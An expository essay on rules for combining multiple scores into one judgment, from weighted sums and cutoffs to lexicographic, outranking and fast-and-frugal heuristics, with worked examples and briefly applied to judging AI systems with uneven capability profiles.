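# Compensatory and noncompensatory rules for combining scores, and which of them fit judgments about AI

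## What does it mean for one score to make up for another?

Compensatory and noncompensatory rules are two kinds of rules for combining several scores into one judgment. Under a compensatory rule, a high enough score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Under a noncompensatory rule, at least some weaknesses cannot be offset by any strength elsewhere. A school that averages homework and exam marks uses a compensatory rule. A driving authority uses a noncompensatory one, because a learner who fails the road test does not get a licence even with a perfect theory test. Psychologists and decision analysts have studied both kinds since the 1950s, partly to describe how people choose among products, jobs and applicants, and partly to help them choose better.

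Many AI systems have a jagged profile, meaning a mix of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the usual human pattern. A system may outscore specialists on one test and do worse than an ordinary adult on another. Whether it counts as generally capable then depends on both the scores and the rule for combining them, which people who argue about the scores often leave unstated.

### The basic rules

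A profile is the list of scores that one person, option or AI system gets on several dimensions, written here as (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). An aggregation rule turns a profile into one score, rank or verdict. The kind of output matters. Roy and Bouyssou distinguish sorting from ranking in *Decision-aid*, an introduction to formal methods for helping people decide. An ordinary examination sorts candidates into categories fixed in advance, while a competitive examination puts them in order.

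The standard compensatory rule is the weighted sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the weights w are positive and usually add up to 1. The plain average is the case with equal weights. The weights set the trade-off rate, which is how much of one dimension makes up for losing one unit of another. If a course grade is 60 percent exam and 40 percent coursework, one exam point is worth one and a half coursework points, whether the student is failing or excelling. Roy and Bouyssou note that anyone who uses a weighted sum assumes these rates stay constant.

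A cutoff is the minimum score required on a dimension, xᵢ ≥ cᵢ, like the minimum height for a fairground ride. Under a conjunctive rule, a candidate passes only if they meet the cutoff on every dimension, as with the driving licence. Under a disjunctive rule, a candidate passes if they meet the cutoff on at least one dimension, as when a university asks foreign applicants for a good result on any one of several English tests. Jedidi and Kohli (2005), in *Probabilistic Subset-Conjunctive Models for Heterogeneous Consumers*, a study of how shoppers screen products, treat both as special cases of a rule that requires at least t satisfactory attributes out of m. The rule is conjunctive when t = m and disjunctive when t = 1, and values in between give requirements milder than the conjunctive rule but stricter than the disjunctive one.

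Under the disjunctive rule, one score above its cutoff is enough for a pass however low the others are, so a single strength can offset every weakness. Decision researchers usually call the rule noncompensatory because scores never trade against each other point by point, so three near misses do not add up to a pass. Because the label fits this rule badly, it is safer to ask of any rule which weaknesses a strength can offset and how large that strength has to be.

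A lexicographic rule compares options on the most important dimension first and uses the next one only to break ties. In symbols, a ranks above b if aₖ > bₖ, where k is the most important dimension on which they differ. The name comes from dictionaries, which order words by their first letter and use the second only when the first is the same. Many newspapers rank countries at the Olympic Games this way, so a country with one gold medal ranks above a country with no golds and thirty silvers.

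MacCrimmon (1968), in *Decisionmaking Among Multiple-Attribute Alternatives*, a survey for RAND, adds two rules that use only one score per option. One ranks options by their lowest score, min(x₁, …, xₙ), and the other by their highest, max(x₁, …, xₙ). Ranking by the lowest score makes sense for chains, because all the links bear the load at the same time and do the same job. MacCrimmon was scornful of using it for decisions in general. Ranking by the highest score makes sense when an option will serve only one purpose and it does not matter which.

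### Where the terms come from

The terms "conjunctive" and "disjunctive" date back to at least 1951, although histories of them often start in the 1960s. Jedidi and Kohli quote a 1951 passage in which Clyde Coombs, a mathematical psychologist at the University of Michigan, described "conjunctive behavior" as requiring several attributes, "each to a minimum degree", and "disjunctive behavior" as combining them on an either–or basis. The ideas arose partly in test theory, where researchers try to explain how several hidden abilities together produce a right answer. McDonald refers to Coombs's conjunctive and disjunctive models in that context in *Nonlinear Factor Analysis*.

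Tversky (1992), in *Clyde Hamilton Coombs*, a memoir of his former teacher, writes that Coombs distrusted the strong and largely untestable assumptions behind psychology's usual numerical scales. Coombs preferred to work only from order, meaning whether one thing is more than another. This helps explain why cutoff rules would have appealed to him, since a cutoff requires only order. His main book on the subject, *A Theory of Data*, came out in 1964. That same year Robyn Dawes, another of his students, published an article on selecting people by several criteria, which applied the ideas to admissions and hiring. In 1970 Hillel Einhorn proposed the conjunctive rule as a rival to the weighted sum in models of human judgment. According to Ogilvie (1978), in *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing*, a dissertation that followed up this work, Einhorn showed that the conjunctive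 model was more appropriate when accepting someone who should have failed has serious consequences.

Coombs's "conjunctive" rule has other names in other fields. Personnel psychologists call it "multiple cutoffs". MacCrimmon calls it "satisficing", a word from the economist Herbert Simon, who thought that people set minimum levels and take the first option that reaches all of them. In Simon's version, the result can depend on the order in which the options appear.

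### Three candidates, four tests

Suppose three candidates each take four tests, marked from 0 to 100.

| Candidate | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| Uneven | 95 | 95 | 90 | 20 | 75 | 20 | 95 |
| Specialist | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 62.5 | 50 | 100 |

Uneven wins easily on the plain average, and would still come first, with an average of 70, after scoring zero on Test 4. If the examiners instead require 60 on every test, only Even passes. If they require 98 on at least one test, only Specialist passes, and Uneven fails despite two scores of 95. Under a lexicographic rule, the winner depends on which test the examiners put first. Uneven wins if it is Test 1, 2 or 3, Specialist wins if it is Test 4, and Even cannot win whichever test comes first.

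The cutoffs matter as much as the form of the rule. With a minimum of 50 on every test, Even and Specialist pass, and the rule doesn't rank one above the other. With a minimum of 66, nobody passes. If the examiners require at least 60 on any three of the four tests, Even and Uneven pass and Specialist fails.

One candidate dominates another when it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one. Roy and Bouyssou point out that the ranking of the two then doesn't depend on anyone's values. Dominance can't rank any of the candidates in this example, because each one beats each of the others on some test.

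No choice of weights can bring the weighted sum into line with the other rules on Even, because no weights put Even first. A blend of 40 percent of Uneven's scores and 60 percent of Specialist's gives (68, 68, 66, 68). This is higher than Even's 65 on every test, so the blend has a higher total than Even under any weights. The blend's total is a weighted average of Uneven's and Specialist's totals, so at least one of those two must have a higher total than Even.

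Wierzbicki, Granat and Makowski (2007), in *Discrete Decision Problems with Large Number of Criteria*, describe a smaller version of this known as the Korhonen paradox. One product scores 10 for quality and 0 for cheapness, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4.5 on both. Again no weights make the balanced product the winner. They report that when Polish legislators made public bodies publish the criteria and weights for each tender in advance, organisers were pushed towards either the cheapest and worst offer or the best and most expensive one. Some responded by adding restrictions on what could be offered. Others added vague criteria such as "degree of satisfaction", which made the tenders less transparent and left room for corruption. This is an anecdote without figures, but the arithmetic behind it is sound. A buyer who would always trade cheapness for quality at the same rate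 has no reason to want the balanced product, so for that buyer the paradox is not an objection to the weighted sum. Buyers who do want the balanced product can use an average that lies between the mean and the minimum, and some of these averages put Even first.

MacCrimmon ran a similar comparison on three imaginary weapon systems described by six attributes. System X had the longest range, Y the quickest delivery, and Z the best accuracy and the least vulnerability to attack. Only X and Z met the minimum requirements on all six attributes. Z ranked first when systems were compared by their lowest scores, while X and Y tied for first when they were compared by their highest. The weighted sum was 6.7 for Z, 6.5 for X and 4.6 for Y. A planner who ranked the systems lexicographically, with speed of delivery as the first attribute, would have chosen Y.

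How much this matters depends on how uneven the profiles are. Even's average, lowest and highest scores are all 65, so it makes no difference which one an examiner uses. Uneven's are 75, 20 and 95. People's scores on mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so many human profiles are less lopsided than Uneven's. There is much less reason to expect this of AI systems, and two people can agree on every score a system has received and still reach opposite verdicts about it.

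### What has to be settled before choosing a rule

People who argue over whether one score makes up for another tend to mix up three separate questions, and they can mistake a good answer to one for an answer to all three.

A ranking by average depends partly on whether the scores share a scale. Suppose the examiners mark Test 4 out of 1,000 and leave the other tests as they are. Even's average becomes 211.25, Uneven's 120 and Specialist's 287.5, so Uneven drops from first place to last although nobody's performance has changed. Rankings by the lowest or highest score can change in the same way, because they also compare marks from different tests. Cutoffs and lexicographic rules avoid this problem, provided the examiners convert each cutoff along with its test, because these rules only compare a score with others on the same dimension.

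Scores on different tests may not be comparable even when every test is marked out of 100, since 65 on an easy test and 65 on a hard one may reflect very different levels of skill. Torgerson points out in the encyclopedia article *Scaling* that a difference of some number of cubic inches is neither more nor less than a difference of some number of pounds. MacCrimmon had to turn words such as "low", "average" and "high" into 3, 5 and 7 before adding them, and called such assignments highly arbitrary.

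Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, argue that overall judgments are possible even in the harder case where the dimensions carry different amounts of information. We may be able to say only which option is better on one dimension, but also that one gap is twice as large as another on a second. Combining the two seems to require throwing away information from the richer dimension or inventing some for the poorer. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya shows that no overall ranking across such mixed scales can meet a set of plausible-looking conditions all at once. Hedden and Nebel reply that the theorem depends on too narrow a view of measurement, though they do not offer a method for making overall judgments.

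Whether offsetting is acceptable for the purpose at hand is a separate question. A committee awarding a general scholarship might happily take Uneven, but one hiring a pharmacist probably should not if Test 4 covers dangerous drug interactions. Better measurement would not remove this disagreement, because it is about what the judgment is for and which mistakes are worst. Roy and Bouyssou ask whether some disadvantages should never be compensated for, and say that science cannot answer this outside a few exceptional cases.

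Whether one ability can substitute for another is also a question of fact. MacCrimmon shows how a weighted sum can get this wrong even when the scale and the weights look reasonable. In the weapons example, explosive yield and accuracy together contribute 2.05 points for a system with very high yield and very low accuracy, and 4.05 for a system with both very high. On these scores, the second is only about twice as good. But a weapon that misses may destroy nothing however large its yield, in which case the first system is nearly worthless. The mistake is in how the sum combines yield and accuracy to represent destruction, so no rescaling of the two attributes separately would correct it.

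The last two questions can have different answers. Decathlon officials add up points from ten events, although a good shot put can't help anyone finish the 1,500 metres, and athletes accept this because the contest is meant to reward the total. Conversely, a cautious driver with poor eyesight may well have fewer accidents than a reckless one with perfect eyesight, but a licensing authority can still insist on a minimum standard of vision. The same two questions apply to an AI system that writes excellent software but reads diagrams badly. An engineer can test whether the system can write a program to read the diagrams for it. Whether that workaround should count towards how general the system is depends on what the person asking means by "general".

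## When is a weighted sum the right way to combine scores?

Anyone can compute a weighted sum from a list of scores, but the result is meaningful only under certain conditions. The main one, according to decision analysts, is that the value of a gain on one dimension must not depend on the scores on the others. The numbers in the sum must also come from asking the right questions, and many problems in practice arise because they don't.

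### Adding values instead of raw scores

Decision analysts usually convert each score into a value before adding:

V(x₁, …, xₙ) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

This is the additive value model. Each function vᵢ turns the score on dimension i into a value, from 0 for the worst level under consideration to 1 for the best. The weights sum to 1. The ordinary weighted sum is the special case in which every vᵢ is a straight line, so equal steps in a dimension's score always add the same value.

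Equal differences in a raw score are often not equally valuable. In *Evaluation and Decision Models*, Bouyssou, Marchant and colleagues describe Thierry, a Belgian engineering student who was choosing among fourteen second-hand sporty cars in 1993. One of his criteria was the time a car needs to cover a kilometre from a standing start. He wanted a time close to 28 seconds and had little interest in anything slower than 29, so going from 29 seconds to 28.3 mattered much more to him than going from 29.6 to 29. A sum of raw times counts the two gains almost equally. Bouyssou and colleagues sketch a value function for him on a scale of 0 to 100, with 0 points for 31 seconds, 40 for 29 and 100 for 28.

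### The independence condition

A person's preferences satisfy mutual preferential independence if, whenever two options have the same scores on one or more dimensions, changing those shared scores equally in both options never changes which option the person prefers. Adding scores requires this because if two options share the score x₃, the term w₃v₃(x₃) appears in both totals and cancels out, so it can't affect the comparison.

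Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that independence is also sufficient when there are three or more dimensions, given a consistent ranking and fine enough scales. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa built practical procedures on this result in 1976. Smith and Dyer (2021) point out in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions* that two dimensions need a further condition on the trade-offs. With only two, independence requires little more than that a better score on one is an improvement whatever the other score is.

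In Smith and Dyer's example of this condition, a doctor compares university posts that differ in salary, location and prestige. Suppose she would be equally happy with $100,000 in Los Angeles and $120,000 in Ann Arbor, at the same level of prestige. If her preferences are independent, she would still be indifferent between the two if both posts were at a famous school, or both at an obscure one. She can therefore settle the trade-off between salary and location once, without considering prestige.

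Preferences about food and wine violate the condition. Many diners prefer red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so no single value for red wine is right for both meals. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2003), in *Conjoint measurement tools for MCDM*, add the example of someone who likes variety and would rather have steak tomorrow if they eat pizza today, but pizza tomorrow if they eat steak today.

Many decision analysts reply that such cases only show a badly chosen list of dimensions, and that variety should have its own entry if it matters. The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's manual for officials, *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), suggests merging the two troublesome criteria into one, which here would be how well the wine suits the food. It also suggests rejecting every option below a minimum level, since preferences among the remaining options are usually independent.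 These remedies are useful to an analyst who can redesign the list, but less so to someone who has to draw a conclusion from a fixed set of test scores.

Preferential independence and statistical independence are unrelated. Bouyssou and colleagues note that a car's cost, comfort and equipment tend to rise together, but that a buyer may still weigh them separately. So the correlation between two tests, whether high or low, doesn't show whether it is right to add their scores.

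Smith and Dyer also show how a sum can go wrong when independence holds. They imagine someone who values a life by multiplying its quality of health, the square root of its length in years, and a term for consumption. Health runs from near 0, comparable with death, to 1 for perfect health. Preferences between any two of the three don't depend on the third, and since the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, a correct additive model exists. (The trick needs every factor to stay above zero. Better health is worth nothing to someone who lives for no years, and there independence itself fails.)

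Suppose an analyst asks this person which level of health is halfway in value between 0.2 and 1. The natural answer is 0.6, but the additive model requires 0.447, because the person would give up the same number of years, 40 out of 50, to get from 0.2 to 0.447 as to get from 0.447 to 1. Adding up values based on the natural answers can reverse a ranking. With consumption fixed and equal weights on health and length of life, one year in perfect health scores 0.57 and nine years at half health score 0.40, whereas the person's own formula gives them 1 and 1.5.

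Smith and Dyer therefore recommend checking a second condition, which they call difference independence. It holds when an improvement on one dimension is worth the same whatever the levels of the others. It fails in this example because better health is worth more to someone with longer to live. Smith and Dyer found published applications that cite the first condition without mentioning the second, and Smith admits to having overlooked it himself.

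### Weights are exchange rates

Weights set the rates at which one score trades off against another, so they only have meaning together with the scales they multiply. In a simple example from Bouyssou and colleagues, if Thierry measures acceleration in minutes instead of seconds, he has to multiply its weight by 60 to keep the same preferences. *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs* (Keeney, 2002) identifies twelve mistakes that people often make in judging trade-off rates.

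Converting every scale to run from 0 to 100 removes the problem with units but leaves a similar one with ranges. Suppose a flat-hunter gives space and commuting time a weight of 0.5 each. The flats on offer have 30 to 70 square metres of space and commutes of 10 to 60 minutes, so 30 square metres and 60 minutes each score 0, while 70 square metres and 10 minutes each score 100. The Near flat has 40 square metres and a 20-minute commute, and the Large flat has 60 square metres and a 40-minute commute. Then the agent mentions a flat of 130 square metres that has already sold, and the flat-hunter extends the space scale to include it.

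| Top of the space scale | Flat | Space | Commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 m² | Near | 25 | 80 | 52.5 |
| 70 m² | Large | 75 | 40 | 57.5 |
| 130 m² | Near | 10 | 80 | 45 |
| 130 m² | Large | 30 | 40 | 35 |

The Large flat wins on the first scale and loses on the second, although the flats are the same and both weights are still 0.5. The change of scale altered the trade-off rate. An extra square metre makes up for 1.25 minutes of commuting on the first scale, but only half a minute on the second. To keep the original rate, the flat-hunter would have to raise the weight on space to about 0.71 and lower the weight on commuting to 0.29, and the Large flat would then win again.

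The same thing happened with Thierry's cars. Bouyssou and colleagues divided each score by the highest on its criterion and applied one set of weights to all fourteen cars. A Nissan came first and a Peugeot second. When they repeated the calculation with only the four cars on Thierry's shortlist, the highest scores were different, and the two cars swapped places. The margins were tiny both times, which is a good reason not to trust the order of the top two in either ranking.

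The question "How important is space compared with commuting?" therefore has no definite answer until somebody says how much space and how much commuting. In swing weighting, the flat-hunter compares specific improvements. They imagine a flat at the bottom of every scale and pick the dimension they would most like to move to the top. They give that improvement, or swing, 100 points and rate the other swings against it, so a swing half as valuable gets 50. Dividing each rating by the total gives the weights. Here they compare going from 30 to 70 square metres with cutting the commute from 60 minutes to 10. If the space scale ran to 130 square metres, the swing would be larger and the flat-hunter should give it more weight.

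In *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, a review of the psychology behind these methods, Morton and Fasolo (2009) give the example of flats in London, which tend to be cramped. If all the flats on offer are about equally small, a buyer should give space a low weight, even if they think space is very important. People don't find this natural. In the experiments that Morton and Fasolo review, direct ratings of importance hardly change with the range of the scale. Swing weights change more, but still less than they should.

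People also tend to give a criterion more total weight when an analyst splits it in two, for example by dividing a flat's "character" into the neighbourhood and the building. Similarly, a plain average of three arithmetic tests and one reading test gives arithmetic three quarters of the weight, whether or not anyone intended that.

### The balanced option that no weights select

A short proof shows why no weights can select the balanced product in the Korhonen paradox. Suppose the three products score (100, 0), (0, 100) and (45, 45) on a scale of 0 to 100, and the two dimensions have weights of w and 1 − w. The totals are then 100w, 100(1 − w) and 45. The first two add up to 100, so the larger of them is at least 50. The balanced product therefore loses whatever w is, although neither lopsided product beats it on both dimensions.

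On a graph, the balanced option lies below the straight line that joins the other two, and a weighted sum can never rank such a point first. If the balanced option had scored (55, 55), it would have been above the line and would have won for any w between 0.45 and 0.55.

The additive value model can avoid this because its value functions can be curved. Suppose the first points on each dimension are worth more than later ones, as with v(x) = √(x/100). The lopsided options now get w and 1 − w, while the balanced option gets 0.67 and wins for any w between about 0.33 and 0.67. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a shopper who prefers three pairs of trousers and no jackets to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. No weighted count of garments can reproduce these preferences. If three pairs of trousers outscore three jackets, adding three more pairs to both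 sides means that six pairs outscore three of each. An additive value model can reproduce both preferences by making the sixth pair worth less than the first.

So someone who objects that sums neglect balance may really be objecting to straight-line scales. But the freedom to choose value functions also lets an analyst put first any option that no other option dominates. The analyst can make each function rise steeply at that option's score, so that every rival with a different profile misses at least one of the steps. Functions that steep are effectively cutoffs. Checking the model therefore means checking the value functions as well as the weights.

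### How much do these choices matter in practice?

Martin and Mazzotta (2018), in *Non-monetary valuation using Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, tested this on the valuation of ecosystem services, the benefits people get from nature, such as firewood and groundwater. They compared four common methods. Two are weighted sums that differ only in their scales. One scale runs from the worst to the best possible score, and the other runs from the worst to the best score among the options compared. The third method, the analytic hierarchy process, scores each option relative to the others, either by its share of the total or through pairwise comparisons. The fourth, compromise programming, measures how far each option falls short of an ideal one. Martin and Mazzotta squared the shortfalls, so one shortfall of 100 points counts as much as four of 50.

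They first applied the methods to four made-up options, using four equally weighted criteria. The table leaves out the analytic hierarchy process, which ranked Option 1 first.

| Option | Scores on the observed range | Average, possible range | Average, observed range | Distance from ideal (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 64, 100, 100 | 63 | 66 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 74, 0, 8, 0 | 36 | 20 | 0.18 |
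| 3 | 55, 64, 31, 67 | 59 | 54 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 100, 100, 0, 33 | 65 | 58 | 0.09 |

Option 4 wins on the first scale, Option 1 on the second, and Option 3 on distance. The winner changes from Option 4 to Option 1 only because the second scale stretches the range of scores. On the third criterion, for example, the options scored from 10 to 75 out of 100, and stretching that range to the full scale increased Option 1's lead from 65 points to 100. Option 3 doesn't come first on any criterion, but it wins on distance because it has no score below 31, and squaring the shortfalls penalizes large ones disproportionately.

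Martin and Mazzotta then reanalysed a published study that compared four uses for land in southern Botswana on fourteen indicators, from meat profits to the diversity of wild animals. With equal weights, both weighted sums ranked communal livestock grazing first, while the other two methods ranked wildlife management areas first. The observed-range sum and the distance method used the same scales here, so their results differ because of how far each lets strengths offset weaknesses.

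The result is less alarming when the weights vary too. Martin and Mazzotta ran all four methods with seven sets of weights, and communal grazing came first in 25 of the 28 rankings. All four methods produced the same full ranking with the weights that local stakeholders had originally supplied. Cattle ranches and wildlife areas changed places more often. In this case the choice of method mattered most for options that were close together, so readers of the original study had more reason to trust its winner than its runner-up.

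### The case for adding anyway

The Department for Communities and Local Government recommends simple additive models for most government decisions, mainly because they are open. Officials have to write down their scores and weights, so others can check them and ask for changes, and there is a record of how the decision was made. The Department also says that these models have a good track record, and that methods that don't allow trade-offs generally don't separate real options very well.

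Making trade-offs explicit is uncomfortable, but it helps people see where they disagree. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office, who decides that another 8 percent of clients must live nearby to make up for five extra minutes of commuting. A business partner who finds this absurd can dispute that figure. Morton and Fasolo point out that people who choose without such help often fall back on simple rules that require no trade-off, such as going by the most important dimension.

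One objection is that the weights people give may not reflect a settled preference. Morton and Fasolo report an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which people chose between two jobs, one with a shorter commute and the other with more social contact. Among people told that their present job had a very short commute and little company, 70 percent chose the shorter commute. Among those told the opposite, only 33 percent did. Both groups were offered the same two jobs, so the trade-off rate depended on their starting point. An analyst might therefore get different weights by describing the situation differently.

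Bouyssou and colleagues object to the false precision of the total. They consider the raw weighted sum useful for a quick, rough draft. They want analysts to vary the uncertain inputs and check whether the ranking changes, which they say analysts seldom do thoroughly. This check seems the right standard for a weighted sum. Adding scores is still acceptable, but a lead of one point in a hundred should count for very little until somebody has tried other reasonable weights and scales.

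Thierry chose his car before he had heard of any of these methods, and he combined two approaches. He first ruled out six cars for poor brakes or road-holding, since he saw no use for a powerful engine in a car that couldn't hold the road. He traded price against acceleration only later, when he chose the Peugeot over the Nissan because 0.7 seconds of acceleration was worth about €500 to him.

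## When is it reasonable to refuse trade-offs?

Thierry refused trade-offs only when he ruled out cars with poor brakes or road-holding. Decision analysts and psychologists have described several methods that exclude trade-offs, which differ mainly in how many they exclude.

### Lexicographic choice

A lexicographic rule refuses all trade-offs. Suppose Thierry had ranked his cars by acceleration and used his other criteria only to break ties. In Bouyssou and colleagues' data, the Opel Astra's acceleration time is 28.9 seconds and the Nissan Sunny's is 29, so the Opel would rank higher. Yet the Nissan costs about €1,350 less over four years, responds better in traffic, and has better brakes and road-holding. None of these advantages could make up for the tenth of a second, and the Nissan would rank lower even if it were free.

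When scores come in whole steps, a weighted sum with extreme weights can reproduce a lexicographic order. For example, giving 1,000,000 points for a gold, 1,000 for a silver and 1 for a bronze reproduces the order of an Olympic medal table, as long as no country wins 1,000 silvers or 1,000 bronzes.

On continuous scales, no formula can produce a single score that ranks pairs by x first and uses y only to break ties. Suppose x and y each take every real value from 0 to 1, and some function u gives a higher number to whichever pair (x, y) ranks higher. For each x, u(x, 1) must be greater than u(x, 0), so there is a fraction between the two numbers. Because a pair with a larger x always ranks higher, the intervals between these numbers can't overlap for different values of x, and each must contain a different fraction. But mathematicians can arrange all the fractions in a single endless list,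 and no such list can include every real number between 0 and 1. There are therefore too few fractions for each x to have its own, so u can't exist.

Real measurements have limited precision, so ties can occur. But the more precisely people measure the first dimension, the fewer ties there are and the less the other dimensions matter. If the car magazines had timed each car to a thousandth of a second, a lexicographic buyer would rarely have needed to look at the price.

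Treating small differences as ties can make preferences circular. Suppose a buyer prefers the car with faster acceleration, but ignores differences of less than 0.8 seconds and goes by cost instead. The Peugeot that Thierry chose is 0.3 seconds slower than the Honda Civic but cheaper, so the buyer prefers the Peugeot. The Nissan is 0.7 seconds slower than the Peugeot but cheaper, so the buyer prefers the Nissan. But the Nissan is a full second slower than the Honda, so the buyer prefers the Honda to the Nissan. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) showed that under some conditions people make circular choices like these consistently and predictably.

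### Elimination by aspects

Three years later Tversky described a procedure, elimination by aspects, that uses cutoffs instead of exact comparisons. Thaler and Sunstein, in *Nudge*, illustrate it with someone looking for a home:

1. Pick the most important aspect, such as the commute.
2. Set a cutoff, such as thirty minutes.
3. Drop every home that misses it.
4. Repeat with the next aspect, such as a rent of at most $1,500, then two bedrooms, then permission to keep a dog.
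5. Stop when one home is left, or when there are few enough to weigh the finalists against each other.

The searcher rejects a home 31 minutes away in the first round, even if the rent is only $700. If the searcher applies every cutoff, the same homes remain whatever the order of the cutoffs, as under a conjunctive rule. The order matters if the searcher stops as soon as one home remains.

In Tversky's own version, the order is partly random, and people are more likely to pick an aspect that has more weight for them. Aspects that two homes share don't affect the choice between them. If the advantages found only in the first home have a total weight of 3, and those found only in the second have a total weight of 1, the searcher picks the first home three times in four. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) showed that the multinomial logit model, a standard tool for predicting consumer choices, is a special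 case of this procedure. Researchers may therefore be unable to tell from people's choices whether they traded aspects off or eliminated options one by one.

### Outranking and the veto

The French decision analyst Bernard Roy's ELECTRE methods compare options two at a time. One option outranks another if it is at least as good on enough criteria and not too far behind on any.

ELECTRE I, the simplest version, measures support with a concordance index, c(a, b), which is the total weight of the criteria on which a is at least as good as b. For a to outrank b, the index has to reach a threshold that the analyst sets. The analyst can also set a veto threshold on a criterion. If a falls behind b by more than this amount on that criterion, a can't outrank b, whatever its other scores.

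Bouyssou and colleagues applied the method to Thierry's cars. The table compares the Honda with the Peugeot 309 GTI, a slower and cheaper model than the Peugeot Thierry chose.

| Criterion | Weight | Peugeot 309 GTI | Honda Civic | At least as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost over four years | 10/36 | €15,980 | €18,971 | Peugeot |
| Acceleration | 8/36 | 29.6 s | 28.0 s | Honda |
| Response in traffic | 6/36 | 35.3 s | 35.6 s | Peugeot |
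| Brakes | 6/36 | 2.33 | 2.33 | Both |
| Road-holding | 6/36 | 2.75 | 2.00 | Peugeot |

The Peugeot has a concordance of 28/36, or 0.78, against the Honda, and the Honda has 14/36, or 0.39, against the Peugeot. With a concordance threshold of 0.65, the Peugeot outranks the Honda unless there is a veto. Bouyssou and colleagues suggest that a veto threshold of about 1.5 or 1.6 seconds on acceleration would suit a driver like Thierry. The Peugeot is 1.6 seconds slower, so the choice between those two values decides the result. A threshold of 1.5 blocks the Peugeot, and because the Honda's concordance is too low for it to outrank the Peugeot, the two cars are incomparable. With a threshold of 1.6, the Peugeot outranks the Honda.

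The weights in ELECTRE I work like votes, not exchange rates. The Peugeot gets the full 6/36 for responding 0.3 seconds faster in traffic, and would get no more for responding ten seconds faster. So a big lead on one criterion can't make up for small deficits on several others, but several minor criteria can together outvote a major one.

Pairwise votes don't always produce a ranking. If the analyst lowers the threshold to 0.60, the Mitsubishi Colt outranks the Renault 19 with a concordance of 0.67, the Renault outranks the Opel with 0.61, and the Opel outranks the Colt with 0.72. The veto on acceleration blocks none of these. Before applying any veto, Bouyssou and colleagues found a cycle at this threshold through every car except the Nissan. They found no cycles at 0.65.

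Roy and his followers accept cycles and incomparability because they want the method to record only preferences with strong support. They think a complete ranking would add judgments the person never made. A Rolls-Royce and a small cheap car may be too different to compare, which is not the same as being equally good. ELECTRE I is therefore designed to produce a shortlist. With a concordance threshold of 0.65 and no vetoes, the shortlist consists of the Nissan, the Renault 19 and the Peugeot that Thierry chose.

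This defence is more convincing for incomparability than for cycles. ELECTRE I treats all the cars in a cycle as equivalent, so at 0.60 it ranks the Peugeot 309 GTI, which beats almost every other car in the cycle, level with a Toyota that beats almost none.

### Fishburn's definition

*Noncompensatory Preferences* (Fishburn, 1976) formally defines the idea. A preference is noncompensatory if it depends only on which dimensions favour each option, not on how large the differences are. Let P(x, y) be the set of dimensions on which x is better than y. If P(x, y) = P(z, w) and P(y, x) = P(w, z), then a person with noncompensatory preferences prefers x to y exactly when they prefer z to w. If such a person takes a better-paid job over a better-located one when the difference in pay is $50,000, they must therefore do the same when it is $50.

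Fishburn proved that a ranking that satisfies this definition must be lexicographic if it covers all the options, with ties allowed, and the person strictly ranks at least three levels on each dimension. Other rules can fail to produce a ranking, as majority voting does with three options that score (3, 2, 1), (2, 1, 3) and (1, 3, 2). The first beats the second on two of the three dimensions, the second beats the third on two, and the third beats the first on two. Anyone who ignores the size of differences therefore has to accept either a strict order of priority among the dimensions or something less than a full ranking.

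This definition of "noncompensatory" is narrower than the usual one. It excludes vetoes, because they depend on the size of a gap, and minimum cutoffs, because reaching one cutoff helps an option only if it reaches all the others. Bouyssou and Pirlot (2002), in *Ordinal aggregation and strict preferences for multi-attributed alternatives*, find that it also excludes some majority rules, such as the rule that an option must lead on more than half of all the dimensions.

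### How well can a single reason predict?

Keeney and Raiffa dismissed lexicographic ordering as "naively simple". Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996), in *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, objected that Keeney and Raiffa had not tested it, and ran a test on which of two German cities has more inhabitants, a question with a right answer.

Their rule, take-the-best, relies on cues such as whether a city has a football team in the top league. Someone who recognises only one of the cities picks it, and someone who recognises neither guesses. Someone who recognises both cities checks the cues in order of validity. A cue's validity is how often it points to the larger city when it separates a pair, which is 87 percent of the time for the football cue. The first cue that separates the two cities decides the answer, and the person ignores the rest.

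Gigerenzer and Goldstein simulated people with different amounts of knowledge about 83 cities and nine cues, and tested each of them on all 3,403 pairs of cities. On average, take-the-best was right 65.8 percent of the time, and multiple regression, which calculates a weight for every cue and adds them up, was right 65.7 percent of the time. When the simulated people knew every cue for the cities they recognised, take-the-best scored 69.1 percent and regression 69.4 percent. Take-the-best used less than a third of the available information. However, the cue validities and regression weights were calculated from the same cities used in the test, so the study did not test how well either method predicts results for new cities.

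In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein extended this work to 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, professors' salaries and homelessness. For the homelessness data, for example, they used a random half of the cities to work out the cue order and the regression weights, then tested the rules on the other half (Gigerenzer, Martignon and colleagues, 2008, *One-Reason Decision Making*). Todd and Gigerenzer (2000) report the averages over all 20 data sets.

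| Rule | Cues used | Correct on known data | Correct on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Adding cues with equal weights | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fits the known data best but loses nine points on new data, while take-the-best loses four. Regression has to estimate a weight for every cue, so it is more likely to pick up accidents of a small sample. Larger samples reduce this problem. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) compared a probabilistic version of the rule with logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes. The heuristic did better on three of four data sets. On the largest, logistic regression did better except with the smallest training sample.

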